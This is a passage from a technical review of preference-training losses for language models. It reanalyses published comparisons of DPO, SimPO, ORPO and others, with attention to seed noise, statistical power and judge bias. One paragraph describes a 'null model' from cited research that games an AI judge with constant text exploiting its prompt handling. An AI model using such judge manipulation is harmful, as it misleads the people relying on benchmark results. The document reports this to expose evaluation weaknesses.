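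Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested published reasoning models under uniform conditions. On AIME 2024, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, the same model's score varied by up to 15 points between random seeds. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. The three Open-RS models had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. In the re-test, averaged over ten seeds, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for their starting model.

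Larger effects remained. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Hochlehnert and colleagues studied reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, not preference losses, but preference losses are tested on the same benchmarks and are subject to the same noise. They advise using at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks.

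### Noise from training

Testing a model more carefully cannot show whether a second training run would have produced an equally good one. A training seed controls random choices such as the order of the examples, so models trained with different seeds differ even when every other setting is the same. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across five seeds.

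This variation is easy to miss. In one set of experiments for that paper, the training software ignored the seed and fed every run the data in the same order, so three DPO runs all scored exactly 51.18% and training appeared to add no noise. After a correction, the three runs scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%.

A comparison of losses should account separately for noise from the choice of test problems and noise from the random seed. Runs with different seeds are all tested on the same 1,319 problems, so adding seeds can show that one loss is reliably better on those problems but not that it would be better on new ones.

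Testing more losses raises the risk of a false positive. If 19 variants all perform no differently from DPO and a researcher tests each against it at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 62%, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

Reporting only the best of several runs causes a related problem. Suppose 20 losses are identical and each gets one training run, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best will score about 3.7 points above the true mean by luck alone, and the gap between best and worst will be about 7.5 points. Two identical datasets tested in the same way would differ by only about 2.3 points. So the factor with more options looks more important, even if neither has any effect. A new loss gets the same advantage if its inventor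 tried 20 settings for it and only one for the baseline.

### What five seeds can detect

Strict thresholds prevent false alarms but also hide real differences. The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size when one exists. Take five seeds per loss, a standard deviation of 2 points and the threshold of 0.0026, which is roughly the design of the twenty-loss comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*

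Each loss's average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.89 points, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.26. With so few runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is itself shaky, and a t-test allows for that by demanding a larger gap. At this threshold the gap must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 5.4 points. The power is then:

| True gap between the losses | Chance of a significant result |
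|---|---|
| 2 points | 3–4% |
| 4 points | about 25% |
| 6 points | about 66% |
| 6.8 points | 80% |

A loss that was truly 2 points better than DPO would go undetected more than 19 times out of 20. The paper's claim of 80% power to detect 1-point gaps can't be right, because most of its standard deviations lie between 1.5 and 3 points. An 80% chance of detecting even a 2-point gap would require about 32 seeds per loss.

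A non-significant result from such a test therefore doesn't show that two losses perform equally. A confidence interval is more informative. If two losses had identical averages in this design, the 95% interval for the gap, uncorrected for multiple tests, would run from −2.9 to +2.9 points. That rules out a 10-point advantage for either loss, but not the 2-point gains that many papers report. To show that two losses are interchangeable, an experiment needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any gain worth having. Because of the same noise, a 2-point gain from a single run per loss is weak evidence that the new loss is better.

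### Judges with preferences of their own

More seeds and more questions do not correct for a judge that systematically favours one kind of answer. Such a bias can distort comparisons between losses, because losses can change the length and format of a model's answers as well as their quality.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the prompt. They asked a GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and had a judge compare its answers with the same model's ordinary ones. The win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one, a difference of more than 40 points without any training.

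Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. The 22.9% and 64.3% became 41.9% and 51.6%. Across models, the correction also raised the win rates' rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

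The correction covers only length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five newer judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, so readers seem to have a much weaker preference for it. A loss that taught a model to add headings could win on such a benchmark without improving the content.

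The evidence is mixed on whether current judges favour longer answers. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred padded answers (+0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including both of these, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of them. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in quality as well as length. Soumik's test of padding is more direct because he held the content fixed and expanded it, but he used only 50 pairs.

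The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that none of eight judges was completely consistent when the order changed, though the more accurate ones changed their verdict less often. Researchers can deal with this by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

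A judge's ordinary mistakes shrink real gaps between models, which is the opposite of the effect of shared preferences. The best judges in the tests by Norman and colleagues agreed with human experts on about 85% of the pairs where the experts had a preference. If a judge picks the better answer 85% of the time and errs at random otherwise, a model whose answers are better on 60% of prompts will get a win rate of 57%. Its 10-point lead over an even split will appear as 7 points.

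In an extreme case, a model can achieve a high win rate without answering the questions. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the question. The text exploited the way the judge model processed its prompt, and the null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, when the best verified real model had 57.5%. Length control did not prevent the exploit. Preference training is unlikely to produce such a text, though, and constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time.

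### A precedent from image generation

Researchers on generative adversarial networks (GANs) faced much the same question in the 2010s. A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones, and researchers had proposed many losses for training them. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets, with nearly the same network design throughout. They tried 100 random settings for each loss on each dataset, then retrained the best setting 50 times with different seeds.

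Lucic and colleagues found that most GAN losses reached similar scores with enough tuning, and that a poor loss with a large search budget could beat a good one with a small budget. They found no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed the "non-saturating" loss from the original GAN paper, and they urged researchers to report the whole distribution of results instead of the best one. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* cites their study as a parallel to its own findings on variants of DPO.

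The detailed results are less even than that summary suggests. Lucic and colleagues scored models by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower scores are better. One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, averaged 21.5 against the original GAN's 26.5 on pictures of clothing and 41.3 against 55.0 on faces, and was slightly ahead on the other two datasets. But its settings, when tuned on one dataset, carried over to others less reliably than the original's, so a developer with little time for tuning might still prefer the original.

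The effect of the loss also depended strongly on the data. A version of the Wasserstein GAN with an added penalty was the worst of the seven on handwritten digits, at 20.3 against the original's 6.8, and the best on faces, at 30.0. Averaging over datasets would hide much of that difference. The experiments also used a single, fairly small network design, and Lucic and colleagues warn that larger networks on more complex images might widen the gaps between losses.

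## How far apart are the losses on instruction following when all else is equal?

In 2024, Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two setups each. For the Base setup, they fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat, which has about 200,000 conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. For the Instruct setup, they started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta had released and trained them on new preference pairs. Each chat model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a ranking model called PairRM scored them, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected answers.

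| Setup | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

(The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.)

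SimPO scored higher than DPO in all eight comparisons. The seven other losses that Meng and colleagues tested, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, mostly did worse than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, was the only one of the seven that ever beat DPO, and by at most 2.3 points.

Much of SimPO's lead on Mistral Base came from $\gamma$, the target margin between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. With $\gamma$ at zero, SimPO scored 16.8%, only 1.7 points above DPO. Without length normalisation, it scored 11.9%, below DPO. In the Mistral Instruct setup, length normalisation was again essential, but setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

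In the same results, DPO scored 18.2% on Llama Base and 40.3% on Llama Instruct. That 22-point gap, with the loss unchanged, is five times SimPO's lead over DPO in the Instruct setup. The two setups differ in both the starting model and the preference pairs, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

### One recipe for eight losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested eight losses with the same training recipe. Four were pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). The pointwise losses have separate terms for the chosen and rejected answers, although Cal-DPO also includes a DPO-style comparison of the two.

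The base models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each was fine-tuned on UltraChat to make one SFT checkpoint, and every preference run for that model started from the checkpoint and made a single pass over the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback. Each loss was tried with at least six values of $\beta$, usually at three or four learning rates, and the best result was kept. The number of runs varied. On Llama 8B, SimPO got seven, all at one learning rate, while NCA got 36. The extra runs favoured NCA, but it still finished well behind SimPO.

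As published, ORPO and ASFT both include an SFT term and have no $\beta$. To compare them with the other losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term, since all the methods already shared an SFT stage, and added a $\beta$ that scales the preference signal.

The test of removing the SFT term from the loss used Llama 8B, with UltraFeedback for both training stages. ORPO in its published form, trained straight from the base model, scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When training started from an SFT model instead, ORPO scored 13.4% with the SFT term and 24.1% without it, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. ASFT gained less, going from 14.5% in its published form to 16.4%.

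Adding $\beta$ helped too. In the main Llama 8B experiment, tuning it improved ORPO by 3.5 points and ASFT by 8.3. On TL;DR summarisation, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, from about 44%. Without it, ASFT would have looked like a very poor loss.

These changes probably explain most of the disagreement with Meng and colleagues about ORPO. They also started ORPO from an SFT checkpoint but kept the SFT term, and it scored 12.2% on Llama Base, six points below DPO. The finding that ORPO matches DPO therefore applies to a modified ORPO, and a developer who uses the published version could easily lose ten points.

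### What the common recipe found

The table gives the best result for each loss on the Llama models. AlpacaEval 2 scores are again length-controlled. For TL;DR, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries on 500 posts.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | TL;DR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 35.6 |
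| DPO (pairwise) | 26.8 | 19.0 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 91.2 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 28.2 | 19.1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 91.4 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 27.7 | 21.5 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 91.6 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 28.3 | 20.9 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 23.2 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 92.6 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 23.2 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 23.2 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 20.8 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 87.2 |

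On Llama 8B, SimPO now leads DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 3.8 and 7.5 in the closest setup from 2024. DPO now scores 26.8%, higher than SimPO did in that earlier experiment. The two studies used the same datasets but different versions of Llama, and they tuned their settings differently, so the cause of the smaller lead is uncertain.

Llama 8B's Arena-Hard score rises by 12.7 points from SFT alone to the average pointwise loss, by another 4.9 from there to the average pairwise loss, and by a final 1.4 with the best pairwise loss. These steps account for about 67%, 26% and 7% of the total gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the shares are 69%, 29% and 3%.

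The largest gain comes from doing preference training at all, so it is due to the UltraFeedback data as much as to any loss. Few developers would skip preference training, so the relevant Arena-Hard scores for most of them range from 13.5% to 21.5%. For those choosing only between DPO and SimPO, the difference is just 2.5 points.

Even those 2.5 points are doubtful, because the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either side of each score, so DPO's and SimPO's overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, the uncertainty on each score is about 0.8 points, so two losses must differ by roughly 2.2 points for the difference to be significant. The pairwise losses span only 1.4 points, but the weakest of them, DPO, is 3.6 points ahead of the best pointwise loss. These uncertainty estimates account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training seeds.

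Answer length may also account for some of the remaining differences. ORPO beats DPO by 4.9 points on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but by only 1.4 after the length correction. The Arena-Hard scores have no such correction, and Meng and colleagues suspected that the benchmark favours long answers. In their Mistral Instruct setup, the model trained with a loss called CPO beat the SimPO model on Arena-Hard, and its answers were about 50% longer on average.

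If two losses produce equally good models, it is sensible to choose the one that needs less time and memory to train. SimPO needs no reference model, which in tests by Meng and colleagues cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks, but the pairwise losses also differed from each other. SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, a gap of 6.4 points, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, however, IPO was the best loss, at 24.5%. A developer working with Mistral would therefore have good reason to care which pairwise loss to use, and the better choice would depend on the benchmark.

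On the 3B model, the eight losses score within 1.1 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. On TL;DR, seven of the eight have win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, differences too small to distinguish with 500 posts, and a pointwise loss scores highest. Preference training itself adds more than 50 points on TL;DR. But when every model beats the same opponent nine times out of ten, the test has little room to show which model is better.

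### Testing the split between pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the pairwise advantage with a permutation test. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. For each division, they computed the difference between the group averages, then counted how many differences were at least as large as the real one. If the real division gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce.

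On Llama 8B, the p-value was 0.014 for all four measures: the raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench (80 questions on which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10). On Llama 3B, it was 0.014 for the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate, and 0.443 for MT-Bench.

The test uses only how the losses rank, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. On Arena-Hard, the p-value is 0.014 for both Llama models, although the average gap is 4.9 points on the 8B model and 1.4 on the 3B one. The four results for Llama 8B are also not independent, because they come from the same eight trained models.

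The grouping could have been chosen to fit the scores, since losses differ in many ways and a researcher who looked at the scores first could probably find some property that the top four share. Later experiments make this less of a concern. Gorbatovski and colleagues had already divided the losses this way in February 2025, using Llama results alone, and the same four came out on top when they added Mistral.

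### Why pairwise losses might do better

The proposed explanation, called the limited-capacity hypothesis, is that pointwise losses use model capacity to change each prompt's average score (its "prompt-specific bias"), while pairwise losses don't.

If a chosen answer has a score of 2, a rejected answer has a score of 1, and $\beta = 1$, DPO pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength, 0.27. ASFT pushes the chosen score up with strength 0.12 and the rejected score down with strength 0.73. The model already ranks this pair correctly, yet ASFT mainly lowers the average of the two scores.

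Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the harm from this depends on how hard the task is for the model. On an easy task, such as TL;DR, the model has capacity to spare. On a very hard one, such as UltraFeedback for a 3B model, it can't do much about the bias or the difficult pairs under any loss. The gap between losses should therefore appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty, as it did with Llama 8B and Mistral 7B.

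To test this, they built a toy problem with 2,000 invented prompts, each with two numerical answers, and added 0.9 to both answers' scores for about half of the prompts. They then trained very small networks to rank the answers, repeating each configuration 1,000 times. Without the added bias, all the losses were equally accurate at every network size. With it, the losses performed similarly in networks with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and performance was similar again with more than four.

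They also measured how much of the variation in the real models' scores came from differences between prompts. This share was higher for the pairwise losses on Llama 8B, which fits the idea that pointwise training removes some of this bias. The results for the 3B model were mixed.

This account is plausible, but Gorbatovski and colleagues have no separate measure of whether a task is easy, intermediate or hard for a given model, and they classify the experiments partly by the gaps they are trying to explain. The account would be more convincing if they had used it to predict, before training, which models would show a gap.

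The other problem is that the best settings had $\beta$ close to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues proved in the first version of their paper that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the gradients of APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO point in the same direction as DPO's. NCA did best on Llama 8B with $\beta = 0.0003$. At that value, even if training had lowered the log-probabilities of both answers by 100, NCA's upward push on the chosen answer and its downward push on the rejected one would differ by only about 6%. That difference could still add up over the roughly 480 updates in a run, but nobody has shown that it accounts for a five-point gap.

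### The same losses on mathematics

Win rates depend on a judge, so Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics, which can be scored without one. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and averaged the scores over six benchmarks and four random seeds.

On the 7B model, SFT alone averaged 22.2%, the pointwise losses 28.8% and the pairwise losses 29.7%, and the scores of the two groups of losses overlapped. On the 14B model, the averages were 24.0%, 30.8% and 32.3%, and every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The 1.5-point gap between the groups on the 14B model is much smaller than the five-point gap on Llama 8B, and is close to the 1.3-point gap between the best and worst pairwise losses, DPO and SimPO.

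On the 14B model, the average combines large gaps on some tests with very small ones on others. Pairwise losses led by 3.8 points on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and by 3.1 on AMC23, another set of competition problems. They led by only 0.3 on GSM8K, where most of the models scored above 85%, and by 0.1 on AIME 2024, where all the models scored about 2%. This is consistent with the idea that the loss matters most at intermediate difficulty, but a simpler explanation is that no method can get far ahead on a test that nearly all the models pass or nearly all fail.

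The comparison of eight losses is weakened by the fact that its two groups differ in more than one respect. ORPO and ASFT are a cleaner match because both use the odds of an answer as its score. On Llama 8B, ORPO scored 7.4 points higher than ASFT on both benchmarks. On Qwen 14B, Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more matched pairs by using the same score in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With the score from the AlphaPO method, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. With a score derived from the forward KL divergence, the averages were 28.4% and 27.5%.

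Those last two figures also count against the claim that the formula for the score is secondary. The pairwise loss with the forward-KL score finished 4.4 points behind DPO, which is also pairwise, and behind all four original pointwise losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues expected a low result because earlier work had found the same weakness. Still, pairwise losses perform similarly only if one leaves out the versions already known to be poor.

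### A wider ranking on a smaller model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen algorithms, by their own count, a mix of preference losses and reinforcement-learning methods that use a reward model. They did more than 3,500 training runs on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were TL;DR summarisation and an Anthropic dialogue dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, and the judge compared each algorithm's best version with the SFT model it had started from.

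Spangher and colleagues name five consistent leaders: IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N. REINFORCE is an old and simple reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of sampled answers according to their reward. Best-of-N trains the model to imitate the best of several answers it has written. These are some of the win rates according to the larger of two judges, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model:

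| Algorithm | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

IPO's place among the consistent leaders is hard to justify. It tied with DPO on summaries, but on dialogue it was 18 points behind and barely better than the SFT model.

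Each win rate is measured on 200 prompts, so the standard error is about 3.5 points near 50%, and a difference between two algorithms is clear only when it reaches roughly ten points. The differences among GRPO, DPO, IPO and best-of-N on TL;DR are too small to meet this threshold. The 21-point difference between DPO and SLiC is well above it, as is the 18-point difference between DPO and IPO on dialogue.

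The judge is a bigger concern, because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at about 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of the time, and DPO's 69% would mean that its answers were better on about 97% of prompts, which is hard to believe of a 2-billion-parameter model. More likely, the judge's mistakes favour some feature that training also rewarded, in which case the win rates overstate the improvement. Spangher and colleagues also warn that some models received high rewards after collapsing into repetitive text.

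Unlike the usual version, their DPO also ran online, collecting new preferences during training, so its score reflects fresh answers as well as the loss. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing a complete method, but it is weak evidence about the loss alone.

SLiC's poor result is the most puzzling, because Tang and colleagues found that its core, the hinge loss, peaked at about the same level as DPO on summarisation. The imitation loss that the full method adds to keep the model close to its starting point may explain the difference. Spangher and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for this term, but not zero. Removing a similar term from ORPO raised its score by more than ten points on Llama 8B.

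## Does the ranking of losses hold across model sizes and reasoning tasks?

The best pairwise losses score close together on an 8-billion-parameter chat model, but may not at other model sizes or on mathematics. Xiaoyi Li tested both in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, published in March 2026. Li wrote software in which two offline runs could differ only in the loss, and completed about 240 runs for roughly $700.

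Every run started from a Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. Li built the preference pairs from model-written answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, while the SFT runs used the dataset's own solutions. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model got right. Dashes mark runs that Li didn't do. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
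|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO is the worst of the offline methods at the three smaller sizes but the best at 7B. SFT is the best of them at 1.5B and 3B but the worst at 7B. Li concludes that results from models of 3 billion parameters or fewer don't predict results at 7 billion. Li's ranking of the factors gives 50 points to model size, 10 to the "training paradigm", 9 to online training and 1 to the loss.

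### Twenty losses at 1.5 billion parameters

The 1-point figure rests mainly on a separate experiment, in which Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five seeds for each. These are some of the results:

| Loss | Mean GSM8K score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 |
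| BetaDPO | 45.8 | 4.3 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 |

None of the 19 losses was significantly better than DPO after the Bonferroni correction. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points. Li takes this to mean that developers can safely use plain DPO. But with only five seeds per loss, the test would usually miss even a true 4-point gain.

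Testing the losses together, however, shows differences that chance is unlikely to explain, even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two worst. Scores from different seeds of the same loss have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so if the remaining 18 losses were equally good, their five-seed averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.1. The averages actually have a standard deviation of 2.4. An analysis of variance puts the probability of that much scatter by chance below one in a thousand. After subtracting the noise, the true averages would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so two losses picked at random would typically differ by 2 or 3.

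The 1-point figure probably comes from earlier runs. Before the twenty-loss experiment, Li found DPO, IPO and KTO within 0.7 points of each other at 0.5B and within 1.2 points at 1.5B. Those runs had the software bug that ignored the random seed. In the corrected runs at 1.5B, the same three losses span 3.2 points.

The same fault casts doubt on the twenty-loss experiment. For 12 of the 20 losses, Li reports that the final training loss was exactly the same in all five runs, which is what the fault would produce. Identical models should get identical scores, because the test always used the model's most probable next token. Yet Li reports a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every loss and doesn't explain the variation. Until someone explains it, Li's p-values and the analysis of variance above are provisional.

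Some of the training also went wrong. SPPO's training loss rose sharply to 84, but the model still scored nearly three points higher than DPO's. Either the scores depend on something simpler than fitting the preference pairs, such as learning how to present an answer, or some losses were run with poor settings.

### SimPO's settings

Li's settings for SimPO were poor, at least by its inventors' standards. SimPO's loss sets a target margin of $\gamma/\beta$ between the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives a margin of 5 nats (units of natural logarithm). To meet it, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be, on average, $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as the rejected answer's.

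That's close to impossible for sensible text. Even if the model gave every token in the chosen answer a probability of 100%, it would have to give the rejected answer's tokens an average probability of 0.7%. The rejected answers in this experiment were model-written attempts at school arithmetic, to which a language model will give quite a high probability.

Meng and colleagues demanded far less in their four setups:

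| Setup | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Lead demanded (nats per token) | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 148 |
| Mistral Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

Li says that each of the twenty losses ran with its published default settings, but this is wrong for SimPO, for which Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is common for DPO, which sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. SimPO averages them, so the gaps between preferred and rejected answers are much smaller and need a larger multiplier.

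The settings change how much each pair contributes to training. The next table shows a pair's weight in SimPO's gradient as a function of how far the chosen answer is already ahead of the rejected one.

| Chosen answer's lead (nats per token) | Li's settings | Settings for Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

With the recommended settings, a pair with a lead of 2 has almost no influence, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. With Li's settings, training keeps pushing apart pairs the model has already learned, almost as hard as at the start. Meng and colleagues found that too large a $\gamma$ lowered the probability of the chosen answers and eventually damaged the model's writing.

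The only significant difference among the twenty losses is probably, in large part, a tuning artefact. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO and DPO for mathematics on Qwen 14B, SimPO finished only 1.3 points behind. Li doubts that tuning would change the overall conclusion, but nobody has rerun the twenty-loss experiment with a sensible $\beta$. However, SimPO ranked first at 7B with the same bad settings, which is evidence against the tuning explanation.

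### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

Whether SimPO ranks first depends on the scoring method. The main results use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Li also reports results with flexible extraction, which can take a number from elsewhere in the response.

| Method | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
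| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

(The 3B figures for trained models come from runs before the seed correction.)

With flexible extraction, DPO leads at 7B and SimPO is again the worst of the four preference losses, although it stays slightly ahead of SFT. Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to unusually well-formatted answers. A strict score above the flexible one is odd, though, and may mean the model gave the correct answer in the right format and then kept writing, so the flexible rule extracted a later number.

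At 3B, whether training helped depends on the marking rule. Under strict matching, DPO raised the score by 6 points. Under flexible extraction, DPO lowered it by 20 points, and SFT and SimPO also lowered it substantially. The 3B results therefore reflect formatting more than arithmetic. At 1.5B, the two rules give scores within 1.4 points of each other for every method, so SimPO's poor result there is a real loss of accuracy.

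Li also changed the training method with model size, training all the weights of the smaller models but using LoRA at 7B. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which may limit the harm that a badly set loss can do. To check this, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found little difference. But two of the three LoRA scores, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, match the original full-training scores to two decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence if the training methods really differed.

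The 7B runs may also have trained for longer. They took about 330 minutes, compared with 12 at 3B, although the model is little more than twice as large and the paper lists the same number of passes over the data. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs after correcting the seeds, so there is effectively one training run per loss. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is also smaller than the 2.7 points that a simple significance test on 1,319 questions would require. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing SimPO for a 7B model.

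### Checking the order of the four factors

The 50-point gap attributed to model size also reflects a difference in prompting, because Li gave the 0.5B model no worked examples but gave the 1.5B and 7B models eight. The strict score does not rise steadily with size either, since the 3B starting model scores 20 points lower than the 1.5B one because of its formatting. A 7B model is still far better at arithmetic than a 0.5B model, and choosing a different reasonable loss is unlikely to close that gap.

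The 10 points for "training paradigm" are harder to match to a specific result. The closest is the 9.4-point gap between SFT and SimPO at 7B. But the four preference losses span 5.6 points at that size, so much of the supposed paradigm effect depends on which loss represents preference training. The direction of the effect also changes with model size, since SFT beats DPO by 5 points at 1.5B but trails it by 7 at 7B. SFT also used different training answers, so this comparison changes the data as well as the method.

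The 9-point advantage for online training is the gap between SGRPO and DPO at 1.5B. SGRPO leads SFT, the best offline method in that comparison, by only 3.6 points, and at 0.5B it is behind DPO. The choice of loss mattered a great deal within online training, at least in these runs. Li also tried GSPO, which applies its correction to the whole answer instead of to each token and scored 39.6% at 1.5B, and CISPO, which failed numerically and scored 5.2%. The 18-point gap between SGRPO and GSPO is twice the gap between SGRPO and DPO, though GSPO's score comes from a checkpoint after one epoch.

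### From GSM8K to MATH

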